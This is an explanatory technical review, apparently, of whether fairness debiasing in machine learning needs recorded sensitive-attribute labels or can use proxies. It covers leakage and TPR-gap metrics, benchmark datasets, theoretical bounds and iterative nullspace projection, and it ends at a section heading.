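# Whether fairness interventions need sensitive-attribute labels: recorded labels compared with learned proxies

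## What a debiasing pipeline uses sensitive attributes for

In machine learning, debiasing means changing a model, its training data or its internal vectors so that its decisions or errors depend less on a person's gender, race or other sensitive attribute. Most debiasing methods take each person's recorded value of that attribute as an input. *Awareness in Practice* (2019), a paper on access to such data for antidiscrimination work in the US, observed that fairness research and software toolkits often assume these records are available. Often they are not, because privacy law may restrict collecting the data, people may decline to give it, or nobody may have asked for it. Engineers then work with a substitute, such as a gender predicted from a first name, a numerical vector computed from a profile text, or the pattern of the model's own mistakes. A pipeline can use the attribute in several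 quite different ways, and how good the substitute has to be depends on the use.

Occupation classification is a standard example. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict a person's occupation from an online biography, with the first sentence removed because it names the job. Their simplest classifier, which used only the presence or absence of each word, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons in the test data and 54.5% of the female ones. The share of a class's members that a model correctly identifies is its true positive rate (TPR), and the difference between groups, here 16.5 percentage points, is the TPR gap. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier found, so a recruiter who searched with it would see a smaller share of women than the data contained. The gap favoured men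 in some of the 28 occupations and women in others, and it tended to favour women more in occupations where they made up a larger share, with a correlation of 0.85.

*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a notation that covers this case and most others. X is the representation, the vector of d numbers that a model uses to encode an input. Y is the task label to predict, and Z is the sensitive attribute. H is a second vector, of d′ numbers, which a text encoder computes from something the person wrote about themselves. In the surgeon example, X encodes the biography, Y is the occupation and Z is gender. The example has no H, but one could be computed from, say, the first name. The aim is to keep Y predictable from X while reducing the information about Z in X.

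A hard label is a person's recorded category of Z, such as "female". A proxy is anything that stands in for the hard label because it carries information about Z. H is a proxy in vector form and contains no categories.

### Four uses of the attribute

A developer who wants to shrink the surgeon gap may need the sensitive attribute Z to learn the intervention, tune its strength, apply it to new people, and check whether it worked.

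Methods usually use the most labels during learning. Reweighting changes how much each training example counts. In the labelled version that Orgad and Belinkov tested in *BLIND* (2022), an auxiliary classifier predicts gender or race from X, and the examples it classifies correctly with high confidence count for less. Fairness constraints require training to find a model that predicts Y well while meeting a condition on the groups, such as a small TPR gap. Adversarial training teaches a second network, the adversary, to predict Z from X, and updates the encoder that produces X to make those predictions worse. Erasure usually leaves the trained model unchanged and edits its vectors afterwards by finding directions in X that vary with Z and projecting out k of them. In their standard form, all of these methods need a value of Z for each example they learn from.

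The use of sensitive attributes in tuning is easier to overlook. Every method has some setting for its strength, such as the number k in erasure, the weight on the adversary, or the steepness of the reweighting. Too little leaves the bias in place, and too much ruins performance on the task. When Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, raised the adversary's weight above 5, training became so unstable that the main classifier never did better than chance. The natural way to choose a setting is to compare disparities on held-out data, which requires labels for the sensitive attribute. Just Train Twice, a 2021 method, trains one model and then a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. It doesn't use Z in training, but Orgad and Belinkov point out that it needs Z to choose among the resulting models. For their own label-free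 method, they chose the most aggressive settings that kept at least 95% of their best accuracy. That rule doesn't need Z, but it doesn't check whether bias fell at the chosen setting.

Applying an intervention to new people often requires no sensitive attribute. A learned erasure is a fixed matrix, and Shao and colleagues multiply X by it without knowing the person's Z or H. An adversarially trained encoder also runs on the input alone. Other interventions need the attribute each time they are applied. For example, a rule with a separate decision threshold for each group requires every applicant's group. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used the group a user had named to correct a language model's representation of that user, by adding a direction for the group to the model's internal vectors. Afterwards the model rated that group the most likely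 one in more than 77% of conversations. When the user had named no group, the researchers steered the model towards a "no information" setting. This generally failed, and the model's answers to later requests for advice or stories mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

Checking whether debiasing worked almost always requires labels. Both the TPR gap, which compares groups, and leakage (how well a classifier can recover Z from X) can be measured only if each test person's group is known. This holds even for methods that avoid labels everywhere else. Orgad and Belinkov tested theirs on data in which each occupation or sentiment had equally many examples from each group, and Shao and colleagues hid Z from their method but used it to score the results. So the published evidence that label-free debiasing works comes from datasets with labels, and a company that has none cannot repeat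 the check on its own users. In their survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) suggest estimating the metrics from inferred attributes when labels are unavailable. Practitioners already do this. In the interviews for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), inference was often the only available way to assess bias, though there were few standard practices for doing it. One interviewee ruled it out for race and sexual orientation unless users had given informed consent.

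### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

The fairness literature uses "unawareness" to mean training a model without Z, for example by deleting the gender column or never asking for race. This is much simpler than using Z, but it fails because the remaining data usually contains information about the attribute.

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured how much information about gender remained in the biographies after they deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr". They trained a new classifier to predict gender from the remaining text, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations so that it couldn't use occupation as a clue. A classifier on word lists reached 65.5% accuracy and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Without pronouns in the text, the neural occupation classifier put larger weights on the word "women" in every occupation,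 which hints at how a model can still pick up gender. Deletion was a useful first step, since it shrank the TPR gaps while accuracy stayed roughly the same. But the correlation between the gaps and the share of women only fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the word-list classifier, and large gaps remained in some jobs.

A network's vectors can reveal a sensitive attribute even when the network's task is unrelated to it. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to tell positive from negative tweets, using data in which race and sentiment were unrelated. A second classifier could still recover the tweet author's race label from the network's vectors 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they made race and sentiment correlated, as attributes and task labels tend to be in real data, the figure rose to 73.5%.

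With language models, the cues can be much fainter than a word like "women". Neplenbroek and colleagues scripted conversations with three small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters). In some, the simulated user disclosed nothing personal but asked for advice on foods (such as miso soup), drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with one group. The researchers then read the models' internal vectors with a probe, a simple classifier trained on plain self-introductions ("I am a 16-year-old"). For Google's Gemma 2, the probe returned "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items, against 7.4% of neutral ones. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Yet when the user asked "What is my race?", or the equivalent for another attribute, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, so an auditor who only asked directly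 would have found almost no sign of these associations.

The exact size of the Gemma jump is somewhat uncertain because Gemma's probe readings drifted towards randomness even in neutral conversations. The users were also templates, so the experiment shows that models respond to the cue, but not that they guess correctly about real people. A wrong guess may be as bad for fairness as a correct one. When users stated a gender and then talked about interests stereotypical of another, the probe on Llama returned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

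Deletion is most common in hiring, and the results there are similar. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés for the Singapore job market, without names but with different languages, hobbies and volunteer work. A model could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, and it used hobbies and activities to help infer gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports biased treatment when anonymised résumés included one added line listing membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The paper acknowledges that a college also signals prestige and region. Its best evidence that race contributed is that the effect fell significantly when race directions learned from a separate dataset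 were removed from the model. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender could still be recovered from German résumés that language models wrote from anonymised profiles, even after explicit gender-neutralisation. This was true of every model family tested.

A second drawback of unawareness is that permanently deleting Z removes the means of checking whether the deletion worked.

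### Three datasets and the origin of their labels

Most of the evidence on labels and proxies comes from a few datasets, and it matters a good deal who or what assigned the "true" value of Z in each.

Bias in Bios, the source of the surgeon example, contains 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched the archive for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The 28 occupations range from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). Nobody in the data stated a gender, so the label comes from the pronouns in the text. The reasoning is that people usually write their own biographies in the third person, so "she" is likely to be self-description. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure the subjects wrote the texts, and that the two-way label leaves out anyone who is neither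 a man nor a woman. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, assigned genders by comparing each biography with a list of stereotypically male and female words, and agreed with the official label in over 96% of cases. They found this unsurprising. The official label comes from a similar list, so Bias in Bios is a rather easy test for a word-list proxy.

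The race labels in the Twitter dialect data took more steps to produce. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, collected 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million US users whose phones had attached a location. They looked up the census area of each tweet, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the racial make-up of those areas for each user. They called the result a "rough proxy" for the author and the neighbourhood. A statistical model then combined this average with the words in the tweets, so a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can be labelled as not African-American English if its vocabulary does not fit. To turn the corpus into a debiasing benchmark, Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets whose race label had a confidence above 80% and took the sentiment label Y from the emojis, which they then removed from the text.

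This race label, Z, is based partly on the author's location, which later papers often give as its source, and partly on the words of the tweet. The model computes X from those same words. Elazar and Goldberg call this an extreme case, in which the language is very predictive of the attribute. The label is closer to dialect than to race, and Blodgett and colleagues state that not all African Americans speak African-American English and not all its speakers are African American. Another category in their model, which most users of the data ignore, matches its name poorly. The "Asian" category ended up collecting foreign-language words in general, and correlated at only 0.29 with the Asian share of users' neighbourhoods.

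Adult is a tabular dataset. Each row is a person who answered the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, and the task is to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Fabris, Messina and colleagues surveyed 558 fairness articles for *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) and found Adult in 118 of them, more than any other dataset. Its sex and race labels are the best of the three because respondents gave them to trained interviewers, although the race categories are outdated. Its weakness is Y, the income label. As *Retiring Adult* (2021) explains, almost all the women and Black people in the data fall below the $50,000 line, so a model can score well on them by predicting "below" nearly every time. A standard classifier is right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, whereas models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups. Moving the income line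 also changes how well each fairness intervention performs, so a method may look good on Adult because of the threshold.

Of these three datasets, only Adult has self-reported labels. A procedure inferred the labels in the other two from text or place, and in that sense the hard label is itself a proxy. Other datasets have similar problems. In the Stack Exchange benchmark of Shao and colleagues, the "explicit" gender label comes from matching users' display names against British baby-name records. German Credit, which is also widely used, has a column that many papers read as sex, but Fabris and colleagues report that one of its codes covers single men as well as women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover the applicants' sex. They add that even when people report their own attributes, they usually have to fit into categories that someone else chose.

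Researchers comparing labels with proxies usually include an oracle, the same method run with the true labels, to measure how much worse the proxy does. When the "true" labels were themselves inferred from pronouns or postcodes, the oracle shows only the best result possible with those inferred labels. A proxy that beats it may capture information about people that the official label missed.

### Kinds of proxy

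Proxies differ in how far they stand from a recorded category. From nearest to farthest:

- A predicted category. A separate classifier assigns each person to a group, and the pipeline treats its output as a record. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) describes training such a classifier on the 20% of a dataset that has labels, and then on as little as 3%.
- A probability. The classifier's output stays as, say, "70% likely female", which preserves its uncertainty. The Twitter corpus comes with figures of this kind: *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) describes them as soft labels, in the form of the estimated share of each message that belongs to each group's language. The 80% cut-off turned them into categories.
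- A cluster. An algorithm sorts people into groups without any labelled person to start from. The one that Shao, Ziser and Cohen propose needs only the possible values of Z and their rough shares in the population. It may settle on some other division of the data than the one the developer had in mind.
- A vector. The pipeline computes H from a name or a profile text and uses it as it is. No one decides which group a person belongs to, or even which attribute is at stake. How well this works depends on how far the information about Z in X overlaps with the information in H.
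- The model's own errors. Orgad and Belinkov train an auxiliary classifier to predict, from X alone, whether the main model will get an example right. If it can do so without knowing the task, they reason, the main model is probably relying on a shortcut, and the example should count for less. Nothing in the procedure refers to gender or race.

A more distant proxy is not worse for every use. Learning an erasure requires only something that varies with Z, and a vector may work as well as a category, or better. Checking for a TPR gap requires much more of a proxy. Predicted categories or probabilities can still be used to estimate the gap, with some error. Clusters give a gap between unidentified groups, and a vector or a list of errors gives no gap until someone decides who belongs to which group.

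## Leakage and disparity, and why they can disagree

Researchers score a debiased model by its leakage (how recoverable Z is from X) and its disparity (how much its decisions or error rates differ between groups). Many methods lower leakage on the assumption that disparity will fall with it, since a model that runs only on the vectors should be unable to treat men and women differently if the vectors contain nothing about gender. This assumption holds for differences in how often each group gets a positive decision, but it fails for the TPR gap, the disparity that most experiments on labels and proxies report.

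### Measuring leakage

To measure leakage, researchers freeze the model and compute X for people with a recorded Z. They then train a probe to predict Z from X on some of these people and test it on the rest. They report either accuracy or the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and an AUC of 1 means the probe separates the groups perfectly.

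The score depends on the kind of probe. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of X, so it mostly picks up differences in averages. If both groups have the same mean vector, no linear probe fitted to that data can achieve a lower training loss than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition linear guardedness. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, may still tell the groups apart. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 for women and equally often −1 or 1 for men. Both groups average 0, but a nonlinear probe can separate them perfectly by checking whether the coordinate is 0.

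A low leakage score may also just mean that the probe is weak. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, treat every measured leakage as a lower bound, since a better probe might recover more. The adversary used in adversarial training is a particularly unreliable measure of leakage. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions got steadily worse during training, yet a fresh logistic regression still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Elazar and Goldberg found much the same in 2018. Overfitting can also hide leakage. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, suspect that it explains some reports of a perfect 0.5 on film-rating data, where their own best model got down only to about 0.6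 on new users.

Researchers can also attach the probe to the model's outputs instead of a hidden layer. Wang and colleagues did this with a network that names the objects in photographs. Their probe recovered the gender of the people pictured 70.5% of the time from the network's output scores alone. Much of this came from the task itself, because a probe given the true object labels recovered gender 67.7% of the time (photos of plates, for instance, contain more women). For a fair comparison, the researchers added random errors to the true labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the network's outputs, which reduced the leakage from the labels to 60.5%. They call the remaining difference of about 10 percentage points bias amplification. It hardly changed when they balanced men and women for each object.

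The best possible probe can never recover more about the sensitive attribute from a model's outputs than from the hidden layer that produces them. It may recover much less, because the model's last step can discard most of the information in that layer.

Some leakage is unavoidable if X is to be useful and Y is associated with Z. He and colleagues give a formula for a yes-or-no task. Let β be the share of positives in one group minus the share in the other. Then knowing Y alone predicts Z with an AUC of

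$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{|\beta|}{2}.$$

In their chest X-ray data, Y is a collapsed lung and Z is the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one, so β is about 0.77 and the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of roughly 0.89. They therefore also measure within-class leakage, which is leakage among patients with the same diagnosis, to see what X reveals about Z beyond Y.

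### Measuring disparity

Write Ŷ for the model's prediction. Demographic parity requires the same share of positive decisions in each group, whatever the true labels. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, measure departures from it by

$$\text{parity gap} = \left|P(\hat Y=1\mid Z=0)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Z=1)\right|.$$

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups, so it compares only people who truly belong to the positive class. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, so that people outside the class face the same chance of a wrong decision whatever their group. A perfect classifier satisfies both, but it violates demographic parity whenever the groups contain different shares of positives.

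For tasks with many classes, such as the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios, each class c has its own gap:

$$\text{TPR}_{c,g}=P(\hat Y=c\mid Y=c,Z=g),\qquad \text{Gap}_c=\left|\text{TPR}_{c,0}-\text{TPR}_{c,1}\right|.$$

Papers usually combine these into a single number, the root mean square over the C classes:

$$\text{Gap}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \text{Gap}_c^{\,2}}.$$

Squaring removes the sign, so a gap that favours men in one job does not cancel one that favours women in another. It also gives large gaps extra weight, so gaps of 0 and 20 points combine to 14.1 rather than their mean of 10. Every class counts equally, so a rare job such as rapper affects the result as much as a common one such as professor. With only two classes, the formula is close to a measure of equalised odds, because the true positive rate of the negative class is one minus the false positive rate.

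An attribute with more than two groups, such as location, has no single difference to report. Shao and colleagues use twice the standard deviation of the groups' rates around their average μ, where G is the number of groups:

$$\text{Gap}_c=2\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_g\left(\text{TPR}_{c,g}-\mu_c\right)^2}.$$

The factor of two makes this measure equal the ordinary gap when there are two groups. In the surgeon example, the rates of 71% and 54.5% are each 8.25 points from their average, so the standard deviation is 8.25 points, and doubling it gives the 16.5-point gap. The more groups there are, the more the measure understates how far a single disadvantaged group is behind the rest. If four groups have a rate of 80% and a fifth has 60%, the formula gives 16 points, although the fifth group is 20 points behind the others. With nine groups at 80% and one at 60%, it gives 12 points.

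### Two constructed cases

Two small examples show that neither leakage nor disparity determines the other. In both, the two groups are the same size and half of each group has Y = 1.

In the stored-attribute case, X has two coordinates, one equal to Y and the other equal to Z. The classifier uses the Y coordinate and gives the Z coordinate zero weight. A probe recovers Z every time, yet the classifier makes no errors in either group.

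In the uneven-feature case, X is a single binary feature. In group A it always equals Y, and in group B it is a coin flip. Half the members of each group have X = 1, so even an ideal probe can predict group membership from X with only 50% accuracy. The most accurate classifier predicts Y = X, which correctly identifies everyone with Y = 1 in group A but only half of them in group B.

| | Stored attribute | Uneven feature |
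|---|---|---|
| Leakage from X (best accuracy) | 100% | 50% |
| Leakage from the output | 50% | 50% |
| Leakage from X within a class | 100% | 75% |
| Parity gap | 0 | 0 |
| True positive rates | 100% and 100% | 100% and 50% |
| TPR gap | 0 | 50 points |

In real data, the uneven feature would be a phrase that reliably marks surgeons in men's biographies but appears more or less at random in women's. Erasing gender from X cannot help here because X contains no gender information. The developer must either find better evidence about group B or accept worse predictions for group A.

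The 75% figure in the table helps explain what went wrong. Among people with Y = 1, everyone in group A has X = 1, but only half of group B does, so a probe that knows Y can do better than chance. He et al. describe a more extreme version in which X equals Y in one group and the opposite of Y in the other. Z can then be determined exactly from X and Y together, even though X alone gives no information about it.

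### What independence guarantees

Any classifier can double as a probe. Take two groups of equal size and guess a person's group from the classifier's decision. If the parity gap is D, the guess is right with probability 1/2 + D/2. The best possible probe must do at least as well, so if its accuracy is p*, then

$$D \le 2p^{*}-1.$$

When X is independent of Z, p* is 50% and D must be zero. Independence therefore guarantees demographic parity for every classifier that uses only X, at any threshold. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* They also prove that if X is independent of Z among people with the same Y, every such classifier satisfies equalised odds. The same inequality holds within a class, with the TPR gap replacing D and the accuracy of the best within-class probe replacing p*. In the uneven-feature case, the within-class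 accuracy of 75% allows a TPR gap of up to 50 points, and the actual gap is 50 points.

So within-class leakage limits the TPR gap, and ordinary leakage does not. Most papers report the ordinary kind.

When the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares with Y = 1, full independence can even create a TPR gap. Suppose 40% of group A and 10% of group B are qualified. Demographic parity requires the classifier to select the same share of both groups, say 25%. It must then reject qualified people who make up at least 15% of group A, and select unqualified people who make up at least 15% of group B. Even if it ranks everyone perfectly, its TPR is 62.5% in group A and 100% in group B. Zhao and Gordon proved that, in general, the two groups' error rates under demographic parity add up to at least the difference in base rates, which is 30 percentage points here.

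Parikh and colleagues found this in real tabular data after removing half of the positive examples from the group that already had fewer. On the Dutch dataset, their strongest method for enforcing independence lowered the best probe's AUC from 0.77 to 0.52 and the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01. But the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the task AUC dropped from 0.90 to 0.71. Enforcing independence within each class instead reduced the equalised-odds gap to 0.03 and kept the task AUC at 0.89, although a probe could still recover the attribute with an AUC of 0.68.

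However, enforcing full independence also reduced the equalised-odds gap somewhat on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and on two chest X-ray tasks. The methods never reached exact independence, and the X-ray probes still had AUCs above 0.6. Within-class independence failed on one dataset, Communities and Crime, where one group had a class with fewer than 80 rows. Enforcing either kind of independence also worsens calibration, because the same risk score then tends to mean different actual risks in different groups.

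The two guarantees also differ in how well they carry over to a new population. If only the share of positives in one group changes, within-class independence still holds because the vectors within each class are unchanged, but full independence fails because the group's mix of positives and negatives is different. When Parikh and colleagues trained models on groups with equal base rates and then increased the difference between those rates at test time, the parity gap of the fully independent model grew from 0.02 to 0.19.

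The conflict also has a linear version, which matters because most erasure methods are linear. He and colleagues prove that if Y and Z are associated and a linear model can still predict Y from X, then linear probes can detect Z in X either overall or within at least one class. In their chest X-ray experiment, a probe for chest tubes on the erased vectors did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so an auditor would probably have passed the vectors. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe could still detect the chest tube.

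### The first systematic comparison

Theory shows that leakage and the TPR gap can separate. Whether they do so in ordinary trained models is an empirical question, and Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, were the first to study it systematically. They compared plain training with seven debiasing methods, all of which used recorded labels:

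- INLP, an erasure method that repeatedly projects out directions that predict Z.
- Adversarial training with three adversaries.
- FairBatch, which changes how often training draws on each group, and EOGLB, which changes how much each group's examples count. Both aim at the disparity directly and pay no attention to leakage.
- Gate, which gives the classifier each person's Z as an extra input and trains it on balanced data.
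- Two contrastive methods of their own. These pull together the vectors of people with the same Y while mixing the groups, either across the whole dataset or separately within each class.

The researchers tested on two datasets, the Twitter dialect tweets, where the task was to predict sentiment, and Bias in Bios. In the tweet data, 80% of the training examples were either happy tweets in African-American English or sad tweets in standard English, but the test set was balanced. The researchers measured leakage with a nonlinear probe on the last hidden layer. The gaps below are root mean squares over classes, in percentage points, and each entry is the average of five runs.

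| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: TPR gap | Tweets: leakage | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: TPR gap | Biographies: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.3% | 38.8 | 87.9% | 82.3% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| INLP | 73.3% | 14.4 | 86.7% | 82.3% | 11.4 | 97.6% |
| Adversarial | 75.6% | 9.6 | 78.8% | 81.9% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| FairBatch | 75.1% | 9.4 | 88.4% | 82.2% | 10.5 | 98.0% |
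| EOGLB | 75.2% | 9.9 | 85.7% | 81.7% | 11.6 | 97.2% |
| Gate | 76.2% | 9.9 | 100% | 83.7% | 9.6 | 100% |
| Contrastive, overall | 75.8% | 11.9 | 54.2% | 82.1% | 15.7 | 76.3% |
| Contrastive, within class | 74.1% | 15.9 | 80.1% | 81.8% | 14.8 | 84.9% |

Gate is a real example of the stored attribute. Its representation contains Z by design, so leakage is total, yet it had the highest accuracy and nearly the smallest gap on both datasets. However, it needs each person's group at prediction time. FairBatch cut the gap on tweets by three quarters without reducing leakage. The overall contrastive method removed more of the attribute than any competitor, but its gap on biographies was slightly larger than that of plain training.

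Its result on tweets also illustrates the inequality above. If the probe were the best possible, a leakage of 54.2% would limit the parity gap to 8.4 points. That limit doesn't rule out the observed TPR gap of 11.9.

The within-class contrastive method clearly failed to achieve the independence within each class that should produce equalised odds, so the 15.9-point gap it left on tweets is not a counterexample to the theory. Because race and sentiment are unrelated in the test set, independence within each class would have implied independence overall, and a probe could not have reached 80.1%.

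Across all the methods, Shen and colleagues found that fairness of the representation (low leakage) and fairness of the predictions (a small gap) had a correlation of 0.072 on tweets and −0.222 on biographies. The exact values deserve little weight because they were calculated from artificial data. The researchers grouped the methods into five families, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each method's five runs and drew 20,000 points per family, so the large sample contains no more information than the few dozen trained models behind it. They also chose each method's settings by accuracy and TPR gap on validation data, which excludes models with low leakage but a large gap.

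The comparison shows that leakage can't be used to rank different kinds of methods. Lowering leakage may still help, since adversarial training reduced both leakage and the gap on both datasets. A proxy method trained on profile-text vectors may therefore leave more leakage than its labelled counterpart and still have an equal or smaller gap, so the gap has to be measured directly.

### Later evidence from images and recommendations

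In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) held the method fixed and varied the bias in the training data. The paper introduces OSCAR, a technique for finding which image regions a biased model relies on, and includes a simple leakage test. For a hair-colour classifier, the most biased training set had 4,975 blond women, 4,975 non-blond men, and only 25 each of blond men and non-blond women. The researchers trained a second model on roughly balanced data. They made the same comparison for a lung condition and sex in chest X-rays, and for Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans.

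Achara and colleagues measured disparity by the lowest accuracy in any combination of label and group, which is the same as the lowest true positive rate. Balanced training raised this accuracy, most on the faces and chest X-rays, but the AUC of linear probes barely changed. With the ResNet50 network, the AUC for gender was 0.982 in the biased hair-colour model and 0.972 in the balanced one. For sex in chest X-rays, it was 0.924 in the biased model and 0.909 in the balanced one. The exception was the InceptionV3 network on the same X-rays, where the AUC fell from 0.877 to 0.758. So biased training can increase leakage, but an auditor could not tell from an AUC of 0.97 which hair-colour model was biased. Achara and colleagues also found that the biased classifiers performed the same after the sensitive-attribute direction was removed.

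Reducing leakage looks somewhat more useful in recommender systems. Vassøy and colleagues trained models on film ratings from about 6,000 users, then used AUC to measure how well a probe could recover a user's gender or age group from the model's internal vector and from the list of 40 recommended films. Training against leakage made the recommendations more similar across groups. The lists reached near-parity first, with an AUC close to 0.5 when the AUC for the internal vectors was still about 0.6. Further erasure would probably reduce recommendation quality without any benefit.

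Comparisons between different models were less reliable. Two debiasing methods with the same leakage in their vectors produced lists with different levels of disparity, and the method that was more efficient on the film data was less efficient on artificial data with more similar groups. Part of the mismatch may be a measurement problem, since it is hard to infer demographics from a short list of films. The researchers' neural probe sometimes did worse than taking the median share of minority users among each film's audience. The study also examined a parity-type disparity, for which theory predicts some link with leakage, and did not examine error rates.

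### How a worst-case bound fits with a missing correlation

Two papers from 2026 appear to contradict all this, because they prove that leakage forces disparity. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, consider what they call structured leakage, in which Z correlates with position along a single direction of X. Let ζ be a person's position along that direction, σ its standard deviation, r its correlation with Z, and p the share of people with Z = 1. The covariance of ζ and Z equals p(1−p) times the difference between the two group averages. Putting this into the definition of a correlation gives

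$$\left|\text{mean of }\zeta\text{ in group 1}-\text{mean of }\zeta\text{ in group 0}\right|=\frac{|r|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

With groups of equal size and a correlation of 0.8, the averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart. L times ζ is one of the functions of X whose output changes by at most L per unit change in X, so the largest difference in average output between the groups over all such functions is at least L times the expression above.

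The proof is correct, but the paper's corollary that any cut-off on ζ produces different shares for the two groups is too strong. Suppose one group is split evenly between ζ values of −1 and 1, and the other between −1 and 3. Their averages differ, but half of each group lies above 0. With a cut-off at 2, none of the first group and half of the second lie above it. A difference in averages therefore means that the shares differ at some cut-off, but not necessarily at every one.

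The bound is compatible with Shen and colleagues' result because it concerns the largest difference that any function of X could produce, while their correlation describes the classifiers that training actually produced. In the stored-attribute case, r is 1 and the function with the largest difference outputs the Z coordinate. Anyone could build that function, but the classifier in the example computes something else and has no gap. Debiasing methods such as Gate and FairBatch change how a classifier uses X but leave the information about Z in place. The two results also concern different disparities, since the bound is about average outputs and the correlation is about errors within a class. The uneven feature shows that those errors can differ between groups even when r is zero.

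Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, have a result that looks stronger because it concerns the average case. They studied ten speech models using 28,800 synthetic recordings, made by combining 120 sentences, 24 voices and 10 speaking styles. Their leakage measure is the overlap between the directions that encode what someone says and those that encode the speaker's voice. They prove that the average squared disparity grows with this overlap, and the two had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten models. But the average is over randomly chosen linear functions of the directions that encode the sentence. Nothing steers a random function away from the overlap, whereas training with a fairness objective pushes a classifier to avoid it. The high correlation is therefore good evidence that leakage measures exposure to bias in a model that nobody has tried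 to correct, but it isn't evidence about the error gap of any particular classifier.

The choice of measure therefore depends on who will use the vectors. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) distinguish a malicious user, who may pick the most discriminatory classifier the vectors allow, from one who only wants accuracy. An organisation that publishes its vectors has to consider the malicious user, so leakage is the relevant test. One that trains a single classifier for its own use can measure that classifier's gap if it has group labels for a test set, but the result doesn't transfer to other tasks. Lechner and colleagues prove that, trivial cases aside, no representation can allow accurate predictions on two different tasks and also guarantee equalised odds on both.

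## Removing an attribute from representations when labels are available

When Z is recorded for every training example, a developer can calculate how the groups' vectors differ and remove the difference. The results are a benchmark for any proxy, and they show how much bias can remain even when the labels are complete.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Most later work on erasure compares itself with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. The method repeats a short loop:

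1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from X. For two groups, the classifier is a weight vector w, and a person's score is the weighted sum wᵀX.
2. Remove from every X its component along w, by multiplying X by I − wwᵀ/‖w‖². Now wᵀX is zero for everyone, so this classifier is useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and return to step 2. Stop when no new classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

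For a two-group attribute, each round removes one direction. The output is a single matrix that combines the projections from all rounds. The developer then retrains the last layer of the task model on the projected vectors.

INLP can need many rounds because the direction a classifier uses usually differs from the direction between the groups' averages. Suppose men and women differ by one unit on each of two unrelated coordinates, and the noise in the second has twice the standard deviation. The best classifier divides each difference by the variance of the noise, so its weights are proportional to (4, 1), while the averages differ along (1, 1). Projecting out (4, 1) leaves 51% of the distance between the averages, which the next classifier can use. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds on biographies that the language model BERT had encoded as 768-dimensional vectors.

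They also compared learned directions with hand-picked ones on GloVe, a set of word vectors. They labelled words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". A linear classifier initially separated the two groups perfectly. Removing ten directions based on obvious pairs, such as "mother" and "father", reduced its accuracy to 80.7%, whereas ten rounds of INLP reduced it to 54.4%. Although the labels came from a single direction, INLP used them to find others that the hand-picked pairs had missed.

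For fairness experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues changed the first step of each round to train the classifier on one randomly chosen class of Y, because gender may be undetectable across a whole dataset but still detectable among nurses. This targets within-class leakage, which limits how large the TPR gap can be. This version therefore needs Y as well as Z to learn the erasure.

### Spectral attribute removal

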